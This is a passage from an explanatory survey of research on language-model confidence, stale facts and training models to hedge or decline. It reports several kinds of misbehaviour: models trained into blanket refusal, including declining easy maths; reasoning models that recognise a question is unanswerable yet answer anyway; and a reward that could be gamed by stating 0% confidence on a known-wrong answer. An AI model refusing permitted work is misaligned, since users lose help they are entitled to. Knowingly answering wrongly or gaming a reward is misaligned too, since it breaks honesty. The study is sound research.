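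This calculation is only a first estimate, because it assumes the models would give the same answers under any penalty. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't specify how much worse an error is than a refusal. If it gave a threshold of 75%, the bold model might decline many of the questions it now gets wrong. To find out, the broker would have to rerun the test with its own threshold in the prompt.

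## Can a model's confidence reveal that an answer is wrong?

A broker who tells an assistant to answer only when it is at least 99% sure has to trust the assistant's confidence. That confidence is useful if it matches how often the assistant is right (calibration), or if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant can have either property without the other, so researchers measure them separately.

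### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

For *n* answers, let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence, usually ten, and adds up the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence in the band − share right in the band|.

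The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states a confidence of *p*, the answer adds on average *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the answer's true chance of being right.

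AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

Now take 100 answers about sport, of which 60 are right. The table shows four ways a model could assign confidence to them.

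| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% for every right answer, 95% for every wrong one | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but a user who sees "60%" next to all 100 answers cannot tell which 40 are wrong. Although the model in the last row is badly overconfident, a developer who had studied its past answers could catch every error by setting a cut-off at 97%.

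### Where the confidence comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation, if the developer releases it, is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the measure is the probability it gives to the word "True".

A user can also ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, but the chatbot generates that percentage as text, so it may depend on how the user asks.

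The third method asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Costa" and "The coach is Costa" count as one answer. If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*,

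semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

For example, a model that has no information about who coaches a club might output "Dietrich" four times in ten and three other names twice each. Its semantic entropy is 1.33, which is a warning. But the entropy is zero both for a model that outputs "Costa", the current coach, every time and for one that outputs "Brandt", the previous coach, every time.

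### Early results

According to Pathirage and Srijomkwan's summary, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate whether their own answers were correct. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning suggested that chat training could undo this calibration.

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, make a similar comparison for facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. They measured confidence as the probability of the first token, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the reference. The base version of a small Llama 2 model scored 27 with an average confidence of 28%, while the chat version scored 32 with an average confidence of 79%. Word overlap isn't the same as accuracy, but a 51-point rise in confidence is hard to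 justify when the score rose only 5 points.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on questions about company finances. Sánchez wrote fictional documents, such as quarterly reports and credit memos, and asked 41 questions about them, three times each. The models could search the folder of documents and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows results for two of the models when the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

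| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Below 90 | 5 | 81.6 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 72.0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below 60 | 6 | 42.5 | 17% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was nearly always about 98%, so it is little help in judging whether any single answer is right. If answers in the same confidence band count as ties, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.70 for Fable 5. Differences within a band could change both numbers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 on a very different task, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated whether it could settle open problems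 in geometric analysis.

Sánchez's grader made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it rejected some correct answers over their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of the six models' answers marked wrong in the full folder had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional regrading, the share was about half. The test had only 41 questions, too few for small differences between the models to be meaningful.

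Models seem better calibrated on questions that clearly have no available answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models reported about 25% confidence on these, which is correct for a blind guess among four options, although they guessed right more often than that.

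Over all 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at higher settings.

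Declining to answer is also a sign of low confidence. In the news test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, five commercial models without search declined 43% to 77% of the news questions but at most 0.5% of the questions about well-known facts. Most of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". A question like "Who coaches the club?" has no such hint, so models that decline unknowable or obviously new questions may still give a stale answer to this one.

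### Forecasts and numbers

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training cutoffs. More than a quarter were about sport. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time, and 28% of its answers above 90% confidence were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, at 74% and 69%.

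Nel's headline figure for GPT-5.2, an ECE of 0.395, is much worse than this but is probably a mistake. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 for all but one of the 300 questions, although the outcome was "yes" for only 40% of them. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, whether that was yes or no. A correct "no" with 95% confidence would then have been scored as a 95% prediction of "yes", which is a large error.

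For a numerical answer such as a company's revenue, a range can be more informative than a confidence percentage. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models on estimating quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini hardly widened its ranges when asked for more certainty. Its 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges did so 64% of the time.

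Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, measured how far each true value fell outside the model's range, and found the margin needed to cover 99% of those values. Widening every new range by that margin at both ends brought coverage close to 99%.

The method guarantees this only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and questions about prices may not. A margin that suits share prices from just before the training cutoff will probably be too narrow for prices two years later, which have had much longer to move.

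### Why agreement misses stale answers

Repeated sampling can reveal a wrong answer when a model guesses differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. But if the model has learned a former coach's name well, it can repeat that name in every sample, and the agreement then shows only that the model strongly favors one answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness on general knowledge and science questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Then they tested how well several methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

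| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting errors that vary, but it was useless for detecting repeated ones. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

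The probes, classifiers like Kazei's, held up better, and reading a second model's hidden states helped further. Tan and colleagues attribute the further gain to different models seldom repeating the same error. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Models may share stale answers more often, because two models with similar cutoffs were trained on many of the same old pages about Brandt. A second model with a later cutoff would be a better check.

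### A probe for changed facts

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect drift, their term for a change in a fact since the model's training. They looked for a signal of drift that the model's confidence might not reveal, whatever answer the model gave.

The researchers used six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. For each model, a question counted as changed if the correct person or company took over after that model's cutoff. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state, to give changed facts a high score. They tested it on facts it had not seen in training.

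A probe could score well just by associating later years with changed facts, so Elbadry and colleagues limited the main test to questions about dates at least a year after the cutoff. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for Llama 2, 0.93 for Llama 3.1, 0.92 for Mistral and 0.83 to 0.85 for the other three models. Eleven other methods, including token probability, semantic entropy and probes for correctness, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. An abstract of the study under another title, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reports 0.80 to 0.93 for the probe and 0.49 to 0.56 for the other methods, perhaps because the study was revised.

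The model's confidence partly distinguished stale answers from correct ones. Entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely, averaged 1.12 for correct answers to unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones, but the groups overlapped. At the cut-off the researchers chose, entropy failed to identify 55% of stale answers, and the model was more confident in 31% of stale answers than in the median correct answer.

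Elbadry and colleagues also found that the weights of the probe for changed facts were almost perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty. This is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because the correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular to each other, even though their scores were clearly correlated. In a better test, the researchers removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the probe for changed facts. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

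### Do other methods really fail?

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that no existing method detects changed facts, but most of the methods they compared are meant to detect wrong answers, which is a different task. The small models they tested were also usually wrong about facts that had not changed, with only 8% to 24% of answers correct, depending on the model.

A perfect detector of wrong answers would therefore do badly on this test. Assume that every answer about a changed fact is wrong, and let *c* be the share of answers about unchanged facts that are right. Pick one answer of each kind. The detector ranks them correctly if the unchanged one is right, which has probability *c*, and it ties otherwise. Its AUROC is

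*c* + (1 − *c*)/2 = (1 + *c*)/2,

or between 0.54 and 0.62 for these six models. The eleven methods, with averages of 0.49 to 0.57, are not far below that ceiling.

This calculation uses the mix of answers in the whole dataset. The test set's mix is unclear, because the paper says the largest group of wrong answers about unchanged facts was for training only. But if the test set excluded that group, entropy should have scored well above 0.5, since invented answers had far higher entropy than correct ones.

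Even a perfect probe for changed facts would miss most of each model's wrong answers, because changed facts accounted for only 8% to 41% of them. For example, it would not flag an invented coach at a club that hasn't changed its coach.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) reports a partly conflicting result. On 400 questions, half with permanent answers and half with changeable ones, a model's uncertainty correlated mildly with whether the answer could change, between 0.23 and 0.29 for two Gemma 2 models. Asking the models directly whether an answer could change worked better. The two studies are compatible because every fact in *The Geometry of Forgetting* can change, so a method that only recognises changeable facts wouldn't help much there. No direct replication of that study seems to have appeared.

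### How could a model register a change it never saw?

A model whose training text ends in September 2022 has no information about a coach appointed in 2024. Its hidden state could still encode an estimate of how likely it is that a team has changed coaches, just as a person returning from two years at sea would expect some football teams to have new ones.

Such an estimate can separate changed from unchanged facts quite well. If 40% of coaches and 5% of owners change each year, then after two years 64 of 100 clubs have a new coach and about 10 of 100 companies have a new owner. A classifier that scores every coach question above every owner question, and uses no other information, has an AUROC of 0.79. It could do better if it also used how long each coach had been in the job, or when a country was due to hold an election.

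Fierro and colleagues found independent evidence that models represent whether a fact can change. They trained probes to tell changeable facts from permanent ones, and the probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on types of fact absent from the probes' training data. A classifier that saw only the words of the question template was right 60% to 64% of the time.

Another possible signal is how long ago the model learned the fact. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained a small Llama model on six sets of invented names, one after another. A probe could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time. After further training on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Developers usually shuffle old and new text during pretraining, so a deployed model may retain little information about when it learned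 a coach's name. The order in which it learned the names of a team's coaches also need not match the order in which they held the job.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that their probe detects what each model has learned, and their main evidence is a comparison of models with different training cutoffs. Llama 2's training text ends in September 2022 and Mistral's ends a year later. Both models received the same text for 618 questions about handovers between those dates, and Llama 2's probe gave the higher score 99.8% of the time. In every pair of models they compared, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

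The researchers say that this rules out any explanation based on the question alone, but they also trained the two probes on different labels, which depend on each model's cutoff. A coach appointed in early 2023 counted as a change for Llama 2's probe but not for Mistral's. Two classifiers that read only the question might disagree in the same way if they were trained on those two sets of labels. Kazei compared a probe for refusals with classifiers that saw only the question, and a similar control could show whether they would.

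The signal seems to have little effect on the models' answers. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a related direction from Llama 2's hidden states, none of 300 answers changed. Strengthening the direction lowered the score of the outdated name, but it had much the same effect on invented names, so the researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible names rather than staleness.

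### Searching when an internal signal is high

Elbadry and colleagues recommend that chatbots check the signal before they answer, and search if it is high. They report no results for such a system and leave it to future work. As a rough estimate, with an AUROC of 0.89, the average for their probe, a cut-off might catch 80% of changed facts and wrongly flag 20% of unchanged ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions were about changed facts, the system would run 260 searches, 80 of them for changed facts, and miss the other 20 changes.

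Other systems already use a model's internal signals to decide when to search. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists three, CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR, whose designers consider hidden states a more faithful guide to a model's confidence than its text. Self-RAG instead trains the model to write a special token when it needs a search. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compares 35 methods for deciding when to search, 27 of them based on established measures of uncertainty. Methods that rely on uncertainty will tend to miss stale answers given with confidence.

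A probe for changed facts could fill that gap, but it is hard to build for a new model. Training it requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and these accumulate slowly. In the published study, Qwen 2.5, with a cutoff of June 2024, gave a former holder's name for only 37 changed facts. The study covered six models, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and four kinds of fact, none of which were scores or prices. The method also needs the model's hidden states, which outside developers can't see in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

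Closing prices change on nearly every trading day, so an assistant would do better to search for them every time than to use a probe to estimate whether the old price still holds.

Confidence remains hard to interpret after a search. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the model's answer. So an assistant that has Friday's report but gives Harlow's old price could still appear confident.

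## How can a model be taught to hedge or decline?

Suppose a user asks a model without search for the latest half-year revenue of Harlow, the imaginary London-listed company. In September 2026 Harlow reported £46.2 million for the six months to June. The model's training text ends before that report, and its latest figure is £43.9 million, for the six months to December 2025. The model could reply in at least five ways.

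| Reply | What the user gets | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "£43.9 million" | An exact figure with no sign that it is old | Compare it with the latest accounts, which show that it is wrong |
| "£43.9 million for the six months to December 2025" | A true statement and a reason to look for newer accounts | Compare it with the accounts for that period |
| "£43.9 million, 60% confident" | A warning that doesn't say what might be wrong | Collect many answers given at 60% and see whether 60% are right |
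| "Between £42 million and £48 million" | A rough size, which is enough for some purposes | See how often such ranges contain the true figure, and how wide they are |
| "I don't know the latest figure" | No false figure, but no figure either | Make the model answer anyway and see whether it would have been right |

Only the second reply shows the user why the figure may be unsuitable. But a grader whose answer key contains only £46.2 million would probably mark that reply wrong, just like the bare figure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tells its grader to count an approximate answer as a refusal if it comes with a disclaimer about the model's cutoff. Training with the first kind of grader doesn't reward the model for adding the date.

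### Instructions and filters

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". This can make a model more cautious without making it better at choosing when to be cautious. *Honest AI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a small Llama 3 model on finance questions from CRAG, without retrieval. When the prompt included detailed instructions on the answer format and when to say "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 69% to 41%, but right answers also fell, from 31% to 10%. Of the questions it attempted, the model got 31% right before the change and only about 20% afterwards. Each test used 100 questions, and the format rules may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

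Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a system prompt that describes when a model should decline to answer. The prompt increased refusals of unanswerable questions without adding many needless refusals.

A separate filter can also be used to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions without search, and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above 65% or, in a second test, 85%. One filter used the model's own P(True) score, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers. The other, a selector, was a version of the same model trained on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong.

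On TriviaQA, the first filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. For every 100 questions, the selector would release about 26 right answers and the filter about 16, and each would release four or five wrong ones. But on NQ-Open, another set of general-knowledge questions, the selector, which had been trained only on TriviaQA, scored worse than a system that always declined.

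Terven and colleagues also tried to train the answering model itself to follow a stated threshold. They found no consistent gain, though they used only 504 training questions.

### Training on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, builds training examples from the questions a model can't answer. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested in *TruthRL*, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the revised set.

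With retrieval, R-Tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 33.1%, and accuracy hardly changed. But it made the model much worse at maths. The original model correctly answered 83.0% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% of them and answered 2.4% correctly.

Stale answers could enter such a training set too. If a model names Brandt as the imaginary club's coach 256 times and the answer key says Costa, the label becomes "I don't know". Unless the model had some way to tell which other clubs have changed coaches, it would learn to decline questions about coaches in general.

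Chen and colleagues used an even simpler rule in their entry for the 2024 KDD Cup contest. To fine-tune Llama 2 7B, they kept the reference answers for comparisons, false-premise questions and questions with a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer, and changed all the others to "I don't know", without testing what the model knew. On 323 questions, the fine-tuned model answered 15.2% correctly and 5.6% incorrectly, and declined 79.3%.

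The entry won the false-premise category in one of the contest's three tasks, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise types of question. It had not learned which questions it could answer correctly, and it even declined to name the 2010 film that Christopher Nolan directed. Chen and colleagues then added a second model with retrieval for film questions, which correctly named *Inception*. In their own test of 300 questions, this raised the share of right answers from 11.0% to 13.6% and the share of wrong answers from 3.7% to 5.0%.

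### Separate rewards for right, wrong and declined

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward in TruthRL is

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for declining
- −1 for a wrong answer.

Answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above one half, as under CRAG's scoring. Wei and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

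TruthRL uses a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two refusals. Under the binary reward, all eight get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL, the average is −0.75, and the refusals become more likely because they score 0. With four right answers, two wrong and two refusals, the average would be +0.25 and refusals would become less likely. Refusals become more likely whenever a group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

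The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval. Most of the refusal rates come from subtraction.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with TruthRL led to about 4 percentage points fewer right answers than training with the binary reward, but 20 points fewer wrong ones. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Without retrieval, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

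Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. A reward of −0.5 moves the break-even point to 25% confidence, and +0.5 moves it to 75%. The last two columns below give the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with each wrong answer counted once in one column and three times in the other.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
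| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The paper calls the neutral reward the best balance, but it scores the models with a penalty of 1, which matches a neutral reward. A broker who wants answers only above 75% confidence would do better with the third model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that changing the reward for declining gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

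### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence instead of declining. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1,

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

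*p*² − (*p* − *q*)².

This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The first term is needed because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, the researchers had left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, including ones covering trivia, science and maths.

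| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model whose stated confidence was always 100% and whose answers were right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The second row shows the same scores, so ordinary training seems to have made the stated confidence useless. RLCR corrected most of this problem, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell by one point. The calibration error on the other datasets was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to two answers that could not both be right.

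RLCR has no separate outcome for declining, so any response that isn't right counts as wrong. By that count, the trained model got 37.9% of HotpotQA questions wrong, compared with 60.3% before training and 37.0% with the ordinary reward. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.01, which encourages the model to answer every question. The user, or the software around the model, has to decide which answers to ignore.

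### When a model learns to decline everything

These formulas describe the behaviour with the highest reward, but training may not produce it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards of *b* for a reply that is never checked, such as "I don't know", and *r* for an answer that passes a check. If a model's answers pass with probability *p*, attempting an answer gets more reward on average when *pr* is greater than *b*.

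Teaching a model when to decline is difficult because an update on one question also changes its behaviour on others. A model rewarded for declining hard problems may therefore start to decline easy ones. In a test on grade-school maths, a small Qwen model had been right on about 70% of the training problems it answered. Depending on the rewards, it ended up answering either at least 60% of a separate set of problems or at most 20%. When it answered at most 20%, it was probably declining many problems it could solve.

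Training can also make a model better at the task, which raises *p*. If *p* rises quickly enough, attempts become worthwhile before the model stops making them. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest giving a large reward for successful attempts at first and reducing it later, a schedule that worked on logic puzzles.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, found a similar problem with questions about dates. Each question in their dataset, TimeQA, comes with a text, and some have no answer. One asks who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, but the text shows she divorced in 1965. A small Qwen model received one point for correctly replying "No Answer" and up to two for a correct answer. The model rarely declined when 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, but declined every question when the share was 50%. At that share, always declining earns an average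 of half a point per question, which may well be more than a weak model earns by answering.

The training also transferred badly. When Zhou and colleagues tested the model on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, it had almost stopped declining. It correctly declined 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, down from 1,266 before any training, and its needless refusals fell from 1,047 to 4.

TruthRL did better on new datasets. After training on CRAG alone, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval gave 24.9% wrong answers on Natural Questions, down from 50.7%, and its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. On GSM8K, the model declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. Rewarding a model for declining can apparently leave its other abilities intact, but a developer would have to check this for each subject.

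### Do reasoning models decline less often?

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer directly. Some lack necessary information. In one, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others have false premises, unknown answers or answers that have gone out of date. The main measure is the share of these questions that a model declines to answer. The grader, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time.

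Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason in writing with the models they were built from. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 declined 46% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 66% for the original. The other model, s1.1, declined 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, on which it is based. The paper's headline drop of 24% is the average of these two differences in percentage points. Both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals on questions that had answers.

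The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally recognise that a problem can't be solved but don't say so. The drop doesn't occur in every reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 declined to answer 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six families of newer open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The reasoning versions were still worse at declining than the ordinary chat versions, even though each model was told that information might be missing. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. A reward that penalises this extra reasoning improved refusals by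 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, though the training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test.

There is less evidence on large commercial models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning settings, but its test used instructions for robots, accompanied by images. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, with an option to abstain, and then replaced the right option with a wrong one. They ran the models only at high reasoning effort, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

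When the right option was present, refusals ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing that option raised refusals by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra's overall score implies that, when the right option was present, it chose that option for about 34% of the questions and a wrong one for only about 3%. Many of its refusals were probably sensible, because it could not identify the right option. When the right option was removed, it should have declined every question, but it chose a wrong option for 26% of them.

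### Tests on facts that changed

Most of the training methods have been tested mainly on facts that stay the same.

| Method | Test questions | Did answers change after the model's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer selector | TriviaQA and NQ-Open | Mostly not |
| Fine-tuning by question type (Honest AI) | CRAG | Some did, with no separate result for them |
| R-Tuning (as a baseline) and TruthRL | CRAG, three other question sets and maths | Some did in CRAG, with no separate result for them |
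| RLCR | HotpotQA, trivia, science and maths | No |
| Rewards on TimeQA | Dated facts with a text supplied | No, because the dates fix the answers |
| Penalty for extra reasoning | AbstentionBench and maths with missing information | A small part, with no separate result |

*AbstentionBench* tests changed facts more directly, although it doesn't train a model on them. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the FreshQA answer keys of 28 October and 18 December 2024. If an answer had changed between those dates, the correct response was to decline the question or add a disclaimer. Models that were more accurate on the unchanged questions tended to do this less often.

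A model without search can't identify which answers changed in those seven weeks. If it added a disclaimer to every answer that might have changed, the benchmark would count some of those disclaimers as needless refusals. The labels are also out of date, because a model with a June 2026 cutoff may have learned the December 2024 answers in training and could reasonably give them.

An old answer key is a bigger problem in training. If the key still names Brandt as coach, TruthRL gives a point for "Brandt", and RLCR gives its highest reward for "Brandt" at 100% confidence. Both methods would teach the model to be confident about facts that were current when someone wrote the key. To make a model cautious about later changes, a developer could train it on questions whose answers changed after its cutoff, with the new answers as the key. The model would then lose points for confident stale answers.

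### How users might react

A company may worry that an assistant that often says "I don't know" will lose users to one that always answers, because users see each refusal but not the errors that refusals prevent. TruthRL's results on CRAG look good, with refusals up 16 points, wrong answers down 24 and right answers up 8. But these figures come from automatic graders, so they don't show whether people would prefer the trained model.

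One reply to this worry is that the threshold can differ between products, as with the broker and the quiz app. Training a separate model for each threshold would be expensive. With confidence scores like those from RLCR, or a selector like Terven and colleagues', one model can serve several products, as long as the scores are reliable for the questions each product receives.

A refusal can also be more useful than "I don't know" if it explains what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that is rewarded partly for giving this explanation. Asked about Harlow, such a model might reply that it has no accounts for any period after December 2025, so the user would know which document to look for.

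Hedges lose their value if they are the same on every answer, like GPT-5.6-sol's near-constant 98% confidence in Sánchez's test. A standard warning that "this information may be out of date" has the same problem, although *AbstentionBench* would accept it. A stated period, such as "for the six months to December 2025", is harder to ignore because it is part of the answer. A user who knows that Harlow reports every September can then see that a newer figure exists.
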